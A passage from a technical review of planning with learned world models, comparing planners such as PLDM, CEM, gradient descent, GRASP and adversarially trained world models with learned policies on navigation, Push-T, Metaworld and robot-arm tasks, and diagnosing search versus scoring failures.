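A second set of tests kept the total near 3 million steps but shortened the trajectories from 91 steps to 64, 32 and 16. Some routes between the rooms take about 90 steps, so a 16-step trajectory covers only a small part of one. The policies that take a goal as input did badly on the shortest trajectories because they learn from states and goals paired within the same trajectory, where the goals were never far away. Sampling goals from other trajectories didn't help. HILP and PLDM did well, since short trajectories still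 contain examples of directions and of how each action moves the agent.

In the third set of tests, the researchers replaced more and more of the good data with random movement. The agent chose a new direction at every step, so it tended to stay near its starting point. The greatest distance between two points in a random trajectory averaged about 10 pixels, compared with about 28 in the good data. HILP and PLDM again performed best. Random movement is a poor example of how to reach a distant goal, but a world model can still learn from it what each action does.

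PLDM's advantage in these tests is less certain because the researchers adjusted its training settings for each Two-Rooms dataset but left the policies' settings unchanged. Some of the policies might have done better on small or noisy data if they had also been tuned for each dataset.

### A new task

Sobal and colleagues tested a change of task by adding a second agent to Two-Rooms that chased the first by the shortest route. The first agent had to avoid it for 100 steps. They used models trained on the good-quality data, without further training.

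To make PLDM plan paths away from the other agent, the researchers only had to change the sign of its planning cost. For HILP, they reversed the direction they gave to the policy. The other four policies can only move towards a goal, so they couldn't be used for this task. PLDM escaped more often than HILP and stayed farther from its pursuer.

HILP may do worse because its policy reverses the direction towards the pursuer without comparing escape routes, which might lead it into a corner. PLDM can predict that it would run out of space and choose another plan. Another policy might do better than both, but it would need to be trained specifically to escape.

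### New mazes

For the last tests, the researchers generated PointMaze layouts by placing walls at random on a 4-by-4 grid while keeping all the open cells connected. All six methods received an image of the maze from above, and all the training data came from random actions.

On a single fixed maze, every method succeeded in 97% to 100% of trials, which shows that the policies could control the ball and learn from the random data.

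The researchers then trained each method on 5, 10, 20 or 40 mazes and tested it on 40 new ones. The training data always contained 1 million steps, so with more mazes there were fewer recordings of each. PLDM did best throughout and generalised well even from five mazes. The researchers also measured how many cells of each new maze differed from the most similar training maze. As this number rose, the success rates of all five policies fell, while PLDM still navigated successfully.

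A likely reason is that a world model can rely on local rules. Adding a wall in one cell changes the ball's motion only near that cell, but it can block the usual route and so change the best action far away. A policy has to work out the new route from the image in a single pass, whereas a planner can search for it by applying familiar rules of motion step by step. HILP has the same difficulty as the other policies because its map reflects the number of steps between places, and one new wall can change that number for many pairs.

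The design of PLDM's maze model may also have helped. Its latent state keeps the layout of the image, and its predictor applies the same small filters at every position, so what the model learns about a wall in one place can carry over to walls elsewhere. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of this design from that of planning.

Later results suggest that the planner's advantage depends on the length of the route. The scores below are from April 2026 and cover an easier and a harder set of varied mazes. They come from *Maze Navigation on Diverse Maze MuJoCo PointMaze Easy* and *Maze Navigation on Diverse Maze Hard* on Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark scores. The ranges in the headings appear to describe the distance from start to goal.

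| Method | Easier mazes (5 to 8) | Harder mazes (13 to 16) |
|---|---|---|
| PLDM (planner) | 100% | 44% |
| HIQL | 88% | 48% |
| GCIQL | 85% | 33% |
| HILP | 48% | 10% |

PLDM leads clearly on the easier mazes but only matches HIQL on the harder ones, where HIQL's subgoals may help it. Evidently, a planner may still fail to find long routes through new layouts even when its world model handles those layouts well.

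Sobal and colleagues tested only simple navigation tasks, and they acknowledge that their results may not carry over to physical robots. The results also may not carry over to gradient-based planning. On Zhou and colleagues' version of PointMaze, gradient descent did far worse than CEM with the same world model, so PLDM could lose much of its advantage if gradient descent replaced MPPI.

Planning was also about 100 times slower. A 200-step episode in Two-Rooms took 13.44 seconds with PLDM and 0.12 seconds with GCIQL. PLDM could still make about 15 decisions per second, which would be fast enough for some robots, but larger world models take much longer.

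### A planner and a policy on real robot arms

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) compared a planner with a policy on robot arms in two laboratories where they had collected no training data. The planner, V-JEPA 2-AC, used CEM to choose actions that would bring the predicted scene closer to a goal image. The policy, Octo, also received goal images.

The planner, V-JEPA 2-AC, had learned from far less robot data than Octo but far more video. Its encoder was trained on more than a million hours of internet video, which contained no robot actions, and its predictor then learned from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Octo had trained on about 800,000 robot trajectories, and the researchers trained it further on the whole collection from which the planner's recordings came.

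The table gives average success rates across the two laboratories, with ten trials of each task in each one:

| Task | Octo (policy) | V-JEPA 2-AC (planner) |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

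The planner did much better on most tasks that involved an object. This fits Sobal and colleagues' finding that a world model can make good use of limited data and still work in a new setting. But this comparison is much less controlled than theirs, because the two systems differ in their visual training as well as in how they choose actions. A policy built on V-JEPA 2's encoder might have performed closer to the planner.

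The planner also had help with the longer tasks. For picking up and placing an object, the researchers gave it pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final goal, so it didn't have to find the whole sequence. It took about 16 seconds to choose each action. It was also sensitive to the camera's position, and the researchers tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

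## Failed search or misleading model: diagnosing planners in 2026

One way to find out why a planner such as Sobal and colleagues' PLDM fails is to change its search or its cost while keeping the same trained world model. Several researchers who did this in 2026 found that planners get stuck on some tasks, but that on others the search works and the predicted costs are wrong.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, ran the most detailed tests. They compared the plans that a planner had tried, called candidates, with a known solution, which is a plan that reaches the goal when the agent executes it. They then sorted the planner's failures into two groups:

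- Search failure: the known solution has a lower predicted cost than every candidate.
- Scoring failure: at least one candidate has a predicted cost as low as the known solution's, or lower.

In a search failure, the planner would have chosen the known solution if it had tried it, whereas in a scoring failure it might have rejected the solution anyway. A scoring failure can come from a poor cost function or from errors in the world model, and distinguishing the two requires another test.

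### Good plans that CEM never tried

Jia and colleagues obtained known solutions for Push-T by replaying 30-step pieces of recorded demonstrations in the simulator and using each final image as a goal, so the recorded actions were certain to reach it. CEM then searched for a 30-step plan by trying 9,000 candidates with the DINO-WM world model, and the agent executed the result without replanning.

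CEM's lowest-cost plan failed on 20 of 64 development tasks. The researchers executed 900 of the candidates from each search, and in 17 of the 20 failures, none of the 900 worked. In the same 17 cases, the known solution had a lower predicted cost than all 900. When they added 100 randomly altered copies of the known solution to the candidates and left the cost function unchanged, the lowest-cost plan succeeded on 63 of the 64 tasks.

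They repeated the known-solution test on other tasks and world models. JEPA-WM comes from Terver and colleagues' comparison of planners. The official Push-T tasks use recordings that neither model was trained on.

| Task | World model | Failures | Search failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, development | DINO-WM | 20 | 17 |
| Push-T, official | DINO-WM | 34 | 29 |
| Push-T, official | JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 |
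| Wall | DINO-WM | 25 | 19 |
| Metaworld (robot arm) | DINO-WM | 67 | 0 |
| Metaworld (robot arm) | JEPA-WM | 85 | 0 |

For Wall, the known solution was a scripted route through the door. CEM often left the agent on the starting side even though the scripted route had a lower predicted cost. The earlier wall example has the same problem at horizon 8. Getting stuck is therefore a good explanation for most of the Wall failures. The number of such failures is slightly uncertain because the researchers recorded only CEM's final batch on this task, and an earlier candidate might have had a lower cost than the scripted route.

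In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) estimated, without using known solutions, what share of failures were search failures. They reasoned that if another planner succeeds with the same world model, cost function and computing budget, the failure was avoidable with that model. The world models they tested read actions in blocks of five, and CEM normally draws all five independently. The random movements partly cancel out, so if each draw has a standard deviation of 1, the average of five has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45. Yin and colleagues instead drew one action per block and repeated it five times, which let CEM try larger overall movements.

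This change reduced failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 trials, so at least 55% of the original failures were avoidable. The share was 74% on Wall and PointMaze and 34% on Push-T. These figures are minimums because an even better planner might avoid more failures. They also count any failure that another planner avoids as a search error, even if the first planner exploited a mistake in the model.

Planners can fail even when their predictions are perfect. *IMWM* (2026) replaced a learned world model with the true dynamics and kept CEM's budget the same. The results barely improved, and the paper attributes the remaining failures to search.

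Search and scoring problems can also occur on the same task. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports that the planning cost often led the planner to reject an available successful plan, but a wider search still raised the success rate. On Push-T, one search over 9,000 plans succeeded in 67% of trials, compared with 36% for repeated small searches that tried 1,920 plans in total. On PointMaze, the repeated small searches did better, with a 90% success rate compared with 77% for the single large search, so the best use of extra computation depends on the task.

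### When predictions hide a good plan

On Metaworld, every failure was a scoring failure. To find the cause, Jia and colleagues calculated the cost of each executed plan from the predicted final state and again from an encoding of the real final image.

They measured how well each cost separated successful plans from failed ones with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen successful plan has a lower cost than a randomly chosen failed one. A perfect cost would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5. With DINO-WM, the cost scored 0.94 on real outcomes but only 0.54 on predicted ones. The cost function therefore worked well on these tasks, but prediction errors made it little better than guessing.

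The model predicted a median cost of 0.32 for CEM's lowest-cost plans and 0.58 for the known solutions. The actual median cost of CEM's plans was 0.63, while the known solutions had a cost of 0. In one task, the model predicted that CEM's plan would open a door, but the door stopped halfway.

The model was especially poor at predicting where the robot's hand would stop. The researchers compared pairs of plans in which both placed the object correctly but only one also brought the hand to its goal. The cost computed from real outcomes ranked the successful plan first in 99% of these pairs, while the predicted cost did so in 34%.

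Searching less didn't solve the problem. On 28 development tasks, cutting the candidates from 4,500 to 450 lowered successes from 13 to 9, and all the failures were still scoring failures. Even the smaller search found bad plans with a lower predicted cost than the known solution.

Results were similar in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, with two models trained on real-robot data. All 25 failures were scoring failures. But these tasks provide little evidence about handling objects, because most tested only reaching, and a robot that stood still succeeded in 69 of 90.

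### Why more search can find worse plans

A simple error model explains both patterns. Let the predicted cost of a plan be its real cost plus an error:

C(a) = C_real(a) + ε(a)

Suppose a planner tries N plans that all have the same real cost, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Choosing the lowest predicted cost then means choosing the plan that the model underestimates most. Let M be the size of that underestimate. For any λ > 0,

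exp(λE[M]) ≤ E[exp(λM)] ≤ N exp(λ²σ²/2)

The first step holds because the exponential function curves upward. The second holds because the largest of N positive terms can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

E[M] ≤ (ln N)/λ + λσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln N)/σ, which gives

E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln N)

The best-looking of 9,000 plans can therefore seem better than it is by up to about 4.3σ on average, and the best-looking of 36,000 by up to about 4.6σ. This selection bias occurs even though the model's errors average to zero across all plans.

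The diagnosis depends on how large the bias is compared with the real differences between plans. Suppose a known solution has a real cost of 0 and every plan the planner tried has a real cost of 1. If σ is 0.1, the model underestimates the cost of the best-looking failed plan by at most about 0.43 on average, so the known solution should still have the lowest predicted cost. In that case, the planner almost certainly failed because it didn't try a good enough plan. If σ is 0.3, the limit is about 1.3, and a bad plan will often look better than the known solution. A larger search then has more chances to find a plan whose cost the model badly underestimates.

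The formula is only a rough guide to CEM. It assumes that the candidates don't depend on the errors, but CEM moves its samples towards plans with low predicted costs. σ should include only the part of the error that varies between plans, because an error that is the same for every plan doesn't affect the choice.

Jia and colleagues tested the idea by giving CEM four times as many samples. The last column shows the rank correlation between the change in predicted cost and the change in real cost. A high value means plans that improved according to the model also tended to improve in reality.

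| Task and world model | Successes, usual search | Successes, larger search | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, DINO-WM | 62 of 96 | 70 of 96 | 0.51 |
| Push-T, JEPA-WM | 68 of 96 | 70 of 96 | 0.24 |
| Metaworld, DINO-WM | 45 of 112 | 43 of 112 | −0.10 |
| Metaworld, JEPA-WM | 27 of 112 | 34 of 112 | −0.02 |

The larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of the 112 Metaworld tasks with each model, but these reductions had almost no relation to the real cost. The contrast between Push-T and Metaworld is clear for DINO-WM. For JEPA-WM, the contrast is in the same direction but could be due to chance, as could the seven extra successes on Metaworld.

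### Two uses for demonstrations

Good examples should help the planner find better plans if search is the problem, but when the problem is scoring, the planner may discard those examples, so it might be better not to use the model at all. Jia and colleagues tested both ideas with DemoProp, a method that looks through recorded demonstrations for action sequences in which the pusher or hand starts and ends near the required positions.

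In the warm-start version, 100 of these sequences replace random plans in CEM's first batch. In the averaging version, the agent executes the mean of the 30 closest sequences without using the world model. Where the table gives two numbers, they are for the two world models tested on that task.

| Task | Trials | CEM with a warm start | Average of 30 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 96 | 80 and 79 | 44 |
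| Wall | 64 | 59 | 3 |
| Metaworld, new tasks | 168 | 100 and 102 | 127 |
| RoboCasa | 90 | 77 and 77 | 88 |

The warm start did better on the two tasks with mostly search failures, and averaging did better on the two with scoring failures. On Wall, CEM alone had succeeded 39 times. Averaging failed there because the recorded agents went through the door at different times, so the mean of their actions usually missed the door.

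A further test on Metaworld gave each method the same 30 sequences. At least one sequence worked in 159 of the 168 tasks. Choosing the sequence with the lowest predicted cost solved 84 tasks with DINO-WM and 87 with JEPA-WM, compared with 127 for the average. When the researchers executed all 30 and chose by the cost of the real outcomes, they solved 134 and 135. The cost function could therefore have picked a working sequence in most tasks if the predictions had been accurate.

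Averaging relied heavily on knowing the hand's goal position and solved only 13 of the 168 tasks without it. Its lead over the warm start came mostly from placing the hand correctly. When only the object's position counted, averaging succeeded 138 times and the warm start 129 and 134 times, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers also trained a simple policy on the same demonstrations. It received the current and goal positions of the pusher or hand, but no camera images, and output all 30 actions at once. The policy solved 41 of the 96 Push-T tasks, about half as many as the planner with a warm start. On Metaworld it solved 128 of 168, more than the planner did with either model. A policy can therefore beat a planner mainly because the planner's model predicts poorly, rather than because of local minima. A policy that used images might have done better on both benchmarks.

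### The same task with a worse model or a more distant goal

Push-T and Metaworld differ in many ways, so prediction errors might not explain their different results. To test this, Jia and colleagues kept Push-T the same and made the world model less accurate by storing its predictor's weights with fewer bits. They classified CEM's failures on 32 development tasks, then tested the warm start on 96 new ones.

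| Bits per weight | DINO-WM: scoring failures | DINO-WM: warm-start successes | JEPA-WM: scoring failures | JEPA-WM: warm-start successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 22% | 86 | 33% | 85 |
| 6 | 80% | 57 | 0% | 85 |
| 5 | 90% | 44 | 38% | 86 |
| 4 | 91% | 6 | 73% | 67 |
| 3 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 1 |

Averaging doesn't use the model, so it solved 53 tasks throughout. The warm start was much better with accurate models and much worse with badly degraded ones. This is strong evidence that the model's accuracy can determine the type of failure, though the accuracy at which the type changes is uncertain. Some of the percentages come from very few failures, such as three for JEPA-WM at 6 bits.

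The researchers fixed a rule for choosing between averaging and the warm start before running the new tasks. Following the rule solved 678 of 960 trials, compared with 530 for always averaging and 517 for always using the warm start. But comparing the success rates of CEM and averaging on the development tasks would have led to the same choices, so the diagnosis is more useful for explaining failures than for choosing between these two methods.

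More distant goals also made scoring failures more common with DINO-WM. When Jia and colleagues doubled the distance to 60 steps and extended the plans to match, 13 of DINO-WM's 25 failures were scoring failures, compared with 3 of 20 at the original distance. With JEPA-WM, 18 of 19 were still search failures. Longer rollouts give errors more time to build up, but the errors evidently grow faster in some models than in others.

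Planners can also fail when their plans end well before the goal. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) found that models ranked robot actions reliably only when the target was within the predicted trajectory or slightly beyond it. With a five-step rollout, this meant targets 5 to 10 control steps away, while the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. Making the predictor 81 times larger didn't extend this range. A rollout long enough to reach the goal raised the success rate from 30% to 47% without more computation.

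### When the distance cost is the problem

A planning cost can also be misleading even when the predictions are good. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (August 2026) showed this in Two-Rooms using a reproduction of the world model from *LeWorldModel* (2026). CEM planned 25 steps ahead and reached 94% of goals 25 recorded steps away, but only 26% of goals 100 steps away.

Prediction error was not the main reason for the drop. Even 75 steps ahead, the model's error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved. The latent states also contained the position information needed for planning, as a linear calculation could recover the agent's position to within about 1.7 units on average. But CEM minimised the latent distance, which, as described earlier, levelled off and then fell as the true distance grew.

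The study then tested two new costs with the same encoder, predictor and CEM settings. The first was the distance between positions calculated from the latent states. The second was based on the number of steps between two states, as predicted by a small network trained on pairs of images from the same recording, without access to the agent's position. The table compares the costs over 50 trials. The middle column shows how much higher each cost was for two points separated by the wall than for two points the same straight-line distance apart with no wall between them.

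| Planning cost | Extra cost across the wall | Goals reached, 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | −4% | 26% |
| Distance between calculated positions | 0% | 88% |
| Predicted number of steps | 24% | 98% |

Predicting the number of steps worked best, even though it measured straight-line distance less accurately. The predicted step count partly accounted for the detour through the door, much as the remaining route length did in the earlier wall example. The new cost functions may also have made good plans easier for CEM to find, so the result doesn't show that the original search would always have succeeded with a correct ranking.

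With the original LeWorldModel weights, the two new costs ranked differently. Using calculated positions raised the success rate from 14% to 70%, while using predicted steps raised it only to 34%. That model's predictions were less accurate, and the step-counting network's error was 74% larger on predicted states than on encodings of real images. Training the network on predicted states as well reduced this increase to 11%, but the planner still reached only 34% of the goals. A learned cost can therefore introduce its own scoring errors.

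The study covers one simple environment and four world models, each from a single training run. It shows that the distance cost can be the main problem, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

A planner can also appear stuck when its search works properly. On a Metaworld task with a wall, the history-dependent cost from *Escaping Latent Traps by Remembering* raised the success rate from 25% to 41%. Because the cost changed, the improvement doesn't show that the original search had missed a lower-cost plan.

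### What applies to gradient descent

Jia et al. and *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* both base their diagnoses on CEM, but some of their findings concern the world model or the cost, so they also matter for gradient planners. If latent distance falls as the agent moves away from the goal, descending its gradient can lead the agent the wrong way. If the world model's predictions are wrong, better optimisation of the predicted cost may not improve the real outcome.

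The proportions of search and scoring failures don't carry over from one planner to another, because they depend on which plans the planner tries. CEM may miss a good plan that gradient descent would reach, or the reverse. The σ√(2 ln N) formula doesn't describe gradient descent, which changes a plan in response to the model's errors instead of choosing from a fixed set.

In Jia and colleagues' official Push-T tests, the gradient descent baseline solved 18 of 192 trials across both models, while CEM solved 130. Local minima may explain much of this gap, but the researchers didn't apply the known-solution test to gradient descent. If its plans had higher predicted costs than the known solutions, that would point to a search failure, while lower predicted costs would point to a scoring failure.

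The gap was much smaller in Yin and colleagues' tests with a world model trained to make paths through its latent space straighter. Each planner had 150 trials per task:

| Task | CEM | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 149 | 141 |
| UMaze (a U-shaped maze) | 137 | 125 |
| Push-T | 101 | 106 |

With a suitable model, gradient descent can evidently do nearly as well as CEM on these tasks. Repeating each action five times changed gradient descent's results by at most six successes per task, and none of the changes was statistically significant. This is unsurprising, because repetition corrects a weakness in random sampling.

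Yin and colleagues also found that how a planner chooses its final plan can affect scoring errors. CEM executes the mean of its elites, while another sampling planner executed the single plan with the lowest predicted cost. When both used repeated actions on Push-T, 35% of the second planner's planned five-step movements fell outside the range of the training data, compared with 0.7% of CEM's. The second planner's median real cost was four times the predicted one, while CEM's real and predicted costs were nearly equal. A gradient planner also executes a single optimised plan, so it may have the same problem unless something keeps its actions close to the training data.

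## Two repairs for gradient planners: GRASP and adversarial training of the world model

Gradient descent did far worse than CEM in many of these comparisons, but it was often unclear whether the search or the world model's predictions caused the failures. GRASP changes how the planner searches and leaves the world model alone, while Adversarial World Modeling retrains the world model and keeps the same planner. Both raise the success rate of gradient planning, though their evaluations use different measures of success.

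### Treating states as variables

An ordinary gradient planner adjusts only the actions, but GRASP (Gradient RelAxed Stochastic Planner) also adjusts the intermediate states, which *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* calls virtual states. Control engineers have long used this approach, called collocation, when the equations of motion are known.

The start s₀ is fixed, and so is the last state, which is the goal g. The basic problem is to choose the actions and the states in between that minimise

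L_dyn = ‖F(s₀, a₀) − s₁‖² + ‖F(s₁, a₁) − s₂‖² + … + ‖F(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) − g‖²

where F is the world model. Each term is a penalty for breaking the dynamics. It is zero only if the model predicts that the action leads from one state to the next. When all the terms are zero, the states form a true rollout that ends at the goal.

Each term uses the world model only once, so a GPU can compute them all in parallel. The gradient also avoids the long product of Jacobians that can make gradients vanish or explode. For a linear model s_{t+1} = As_t + Ba_t, the paper proves that the largest curvature of this cost is at most 6(1 + ‖A‖² + ‖B‖²), however long the plan. With A = 1.1 and B = 1, this limit is about 19, while the largest curvature of the ordinary cost for a 50-step plan is at least 22,800.

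Virtual states can also pass through places that the agent can't. In the earlier wall example, suppose that the wall is half a unit thick and the plan has 11 steps. A chain of states can run straight through the wall to the goal, with one step that jumps across the wall and adds 0.25 to the penalty. Moving that jump up the wall leaves the penalty at 0.25 until the chain clears the top, when the penalty falls to zero. An ordinary planner's cost rises all the way up the wall. The new cost is flat there instead, but gradient descent still can't cross the flat stretch because it has no gradient to follow.

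GRASP therefore adds random noise to the virtual states, but not to the actions, after each update. The noise lets the states move across flat regions of the loss and out of shallow local minima. According to the paper, a difficult plan often depends on one or a few intermediate states, such as a position in a doorway, and varying the states directly finds these states faster than varying the actions that lead to them.

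### Why GRASP blocks some of the gradients

Adjusting states through a neural network gives the planner a new way to exploit the model. The researchers took states far from the goal and changed each one slightly, following the gradient. From the altered state, the model predicted that an action of zero would reach the goal in one step. Image classifiers have the same weakness, since tiny changes to a picture can completely change their output.

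In *GRASP*, a conference poster about the method, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues attribute the problem to the number of dimensions. The training data densely cover the low-dimensional action space, but real images occupy only a small part of the high-dimensional latent space. In DINO-WM, for example, a block of five Push-T actions contains 10 numbers and a latent state contains 75,264.

GRASP's remedy is to treat a virtual state as a constant whenever it enters the world model. A bar marks these constants in the full cost:

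L = Σ ‖F(s̄_t, a_t) − s_{t+1}‖² + γ Σ ‖F(s̄_t, a_t) − g‖²

The first sum moves each virtual state only towards the model's prediction from the previous state, not towards a state from which the rest of the plan would work. On its own, this sum would let the chain settle wherever the current actions lead. The second sum, the dense goal term, pulls the prediction at every step towards the goal, and γ sets the strength of the pull.

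Blocking the gradients has an unavoidable drawback, which the paper states as a theorem. If a differentiable objective function is built from the states, the actions and the model's one-step predictions, and its gradients for the states ignore how the model responds to a change of state, then its minima can't be exactly the plans that obey the dynamics.

The proof needs only a two-step plan. If the gradient for the middle state s₁ doesn't depend on the model's response, the cost can't depend on F(s₁, a₁), the outcome of the second action. Two world models can make the same predictions for the first action but differ in which middle state leads to the goal. The cost would then have the same minima for both models, even though they require different plans.

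GRASP's cost therefore can't guarantee a valid plan, and the dense goal term also makes it greedy. In the linear case without noise, the paper notes, the search settles on a rollout that heads straight for the goal at every step. That is the behaviour that traps an agent behind a wall. Noise and regular checks against full rollouts have to make up for it. The complete search works as follows:

1. Place the virtual states along a straight line from the start to the goal in latent space, with some noise, and set every action to zero.
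2. Compute the model's prediction from each virtual state in parallel.
3. Move each virtual state towards the prediction from the one before it, and add noise.
4. Adjust each action so that its prediction moves closer to the next virtual state and to the goal.
5. At regular intervals, roll out the actions from the true start, replace the virtual states with the result, and take some ordinary gradient steps on the final distance to the goal.
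6. Repeat from step 2, and return the actions at the end.

The noise in step 3 doesn't build up along the plan. If the predictions stay fixed, each virtual state fluctuates around its prediction with variance σ²/(4η(1 − η)), where σ is the size of the noise and η is the step size. In an ordinary rollout, noise added early passes through all the later predictions and may grow.

### GRASP on long Push-T plans

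The main test used DINO-WM on Push-T, with 500 trials for each planner and horizon. The table gives success rates, followed by the median planning time in successful trials.

| Horizon | CEM | Gradient descent | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61.4% (35.3 s) | 51.0% (18.0 s) | 59.0% (8.5 s) |
| 50 | 30.2% (96.2 s) | 37.6% (76.3 s) | 43.4% (15.2 s) |
| 60 | 7.2% (83.1 s) | 16.4% (146.5 s) | 26.2% (49.1 s) |
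| 70 | 7.8% (156.1 s) | 12.0% (103.1 s) | 16.0% (79.9 s) |
| 80 | 2.8% (132.2 s) | 6.4% (161.3 s) | 10.4% (58.9 s) |

Plain gradient descent beat CEM at every horizon of 50 steps or more. If local minima were the main obstacle, CEM should have kept its advantage on these harder problems, because it plans by sampling. A likely reason it didn't is that CEM struggles with large numbers of variables, and an 80-step plan has twice as many as a 40-step plan.

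GRASP did better than gradient descent at every horizon, most clearly at 60 steps. Taken alone, its lead at 50 or 70 steps could be chance, but GRASP was ahead each time. It was also much faster, and at 40 steps speed was its only advantage over CEM. At 60 steps and beyond, all three planners failed in most trials.

On plans of 10 to 30 steps, GRASP did not consistently succeed more often than the other planners. Its success rate on 30-step Push-T plans was 75.2%, compared with 76.0% for CEM and 69.0% for gradient descent, but it took 9.1 seconds while the others took more than 23.

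The researchers then changed one part of GRASP at a time on the 40-step problems:

| Version of GRASP | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 59.0% |
| No full-rollout steps | 1.6% |
| 10 gradient steps per full-rollout phase instead of 25 | 48.0% |
| No noise | 54.8% |
| Twice the noise | 50.6% |
| State gradients not blocked | 46.6% |

The full-rollout steps matter most. Without them GRASP almost never succeeds, whereas ordinary gradient descent alone succeeds about half the time. The virtual states therefore supplement ordinary descent, apparently by moving the plan to places from which descent works better.

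Blocking the state gradients also makes a clear difference. LatCo, an earlier planner that uses virtual states without blocking these gradients, succeeded in 15.0% of trials at 40 steps and none at 70. Removing the noise lowers GRASP's success rate by 4.2 points, which could easily be chance with 500 trials per version. The noise is meant to help GRASP escape local minima, so the ablation is weak evidence that escaping them explains its success. Escaping them may matter more at 60 steps, where the researchers didn't repeat the ablation.

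A simpler alternative is to add noise to an ordinary gradient planner. The best of several such versions reached 55.8% at 40 steps, which isn't reliably different from GRASP's score.

The paper also plots the cost of 50-step Push-T plans along two random directions in action space. The ordinary cost looks jagged and GRASP's looks smooth. But these are different functions, and actions with a low GRASP cost don't necessarily reach the goal, so the smoother surface is useful only if its low points are good plans or lead to them.

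### Success inside the model

Every success rate in the paper is the share of plans that the world model predicts will reach the goal. The agent never executes the plans in the simulator, so a plan that exploits the model's errors counts as a success. The experiment therefore measures search but not model exploitation. GRASP's blocked gradients reduce one kind of exploitation, but its full-rollout steps still differentiate through the whole chain of predictions.

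Results from the simulator suggest that this matters. Inside the model, plain gradient descent solved 92% to 95% of the 20-step and 30-step problems on PointMaze and on a version of Wall. When Agrawal and colleagues, also using DINO-WM, executed 25-step plans in the simulator, gradient descent succeeded in 12% of trials on PointMaze and 2% on Wall. Adam raised these rates only to 24% and 10%.

The two groups used different optimiser settings and tests, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, local minima in the cost would lower success inside the model as well as outside it. A planner that succeeds almost every time in the model but rarely in the simulator is probably exploiting errors in the model. For PointMaze, this agrees with the earlier evidence of model exploitation.

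In their later poster, Psenka and colleagues test GRASP on other models. With LeWorldModel, GRASP succeeded in 70% of Reacher trials with 75-step plans, compared with 42% for gradient descent and 38% for CEM. On a cube task it scored 68%, compared with 50% for gradient descent and 64% for CEM. It also did best on 75-step Push-T plans (46%, against 26% and 22%) and on a Metaworld reaching task with JEPA-WM (19%, against 6% and 12%).

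These tests extend GRASP's lead beyond DINO-WM, but they didn't all use the same method. On Push-T, CEM replaced gradient descent in the full-rollout steps. On the cube and Metaworld tasks, the noise and the strength of the goal term changed during the search.

### The gap between training and planning

Agrawal and colleagues start from the difference between how a world model is trained and how a planner uses it. The model learns to make accurate predictions along recorded trajectories, but a gradient planner searches for any actions that lower the predicted cost, including actions unlike those in the recordings.

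They call this mismatch the train-test gap. To measure it, they compare the model's prediction errors on expert trajectories with its errors on planned ones. The error at each step is the squared distance between the model's next state and the simulator's:

Δ_t = ‖f(Φ(s_t), a_t) − Φ(h(s_t, a_t))‖²

Here f is the world model, h is the simulator and Φ is the image encoder. On Push-T, DINO-WM made larger errors on gradient-planned actions than on expert actions. The researchers suggest that the planner performs poorly because it leads the model into unfamiliar states, where errors build up, and because the planning objective has many poor local minima and flat regions.

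These two problems can occur separately. Suppose that an action a moves an object by exactly a, but the model predicts

f(a) = a + 0.1 sin(50a)

The prediction is never wrong by more than 0.1, but its slope varies between −4 and 6. If the goal is at 3 and gradient descent starts near 0 with small steps, it gets stuck in a local minimum less than 0.13 from its starting point. The model creates this local minimum, since the real cost has only one minimum.

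Ordinary training may leave such ripples in place because it measures the model's error only at the recorded actions. If a recorded action falls where the ripple is zero, the training error is zero. Adversarial training can shift that action by up to 0.05, which can raise the error to 0.13 with the ripple but only to 0.05 without it. Training against the worst shift therefore favours a smoother model.

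### Training against the worst small change

Adversarial World Modeling turns this idea into a min-max objective:

min over θ: E[max over δ_z, δ_a: ‖f_θ(Φ(o_t) + δ_z, a_t + δ_a) − Φ(o_{t+1})‖²]

The inner part searches for small changes to the latent state and the action, δ_z and δ_a, that maximize the prediction error, with each entry limited to a set radius. The outer part adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce that worst-case error. The target is still the encoding of the actual next image, o_{t+1}, so the model learns to give nearly the same output when its input changes slightly.

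Very large changes would presumably teach the model to ignore actions. The method worked well over a wide range of radii, up to one standard deviation for actions and half a standard deviation for latent states.

Finding the worst change exactly would take a search of its own, so the method approximates it with a single gradient step:

1. Choose random changes within the allowed radius.
2. Compute how the prediction error depends on each entry of the changes.
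3. Move every entry by 1.25 times the radius in the direction that increases the error, using only the sign of its gradient.
4. Cut back any entry that now exceeds the radius.
5. Train the model to predict the recorded next state from the altered inputs.

A stronger attack that takes several gradient steps gave similar planning results but needed more computation. Adversarial training needs no simulator or new recordings because it alters existing data.

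To see how the training changed the cost surface, the researchers computed the costs of 2,500 Push-T plans with the original and retrained models. The plans formed a grid on the plane containing the expert's plan and the plans that gradient descent found with each model. The retrained model gave a smoother surface with a wider basin around the best plan. This is direct evidence of smoothing, but a two-dimensional slice can't show how many local minima remain in the full 50-dimensional space of plans.

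### Results in the simulator

Unlike the GRASP tests, these trials ran the plans in the simulator. The table shows success rates from the revised version of the paper. The gradient planner used Adam, and both planners replanned during each trial.

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | Gradient planner, after adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 92% | 92% |
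| PointMaze | 68% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | 76% | 66% |

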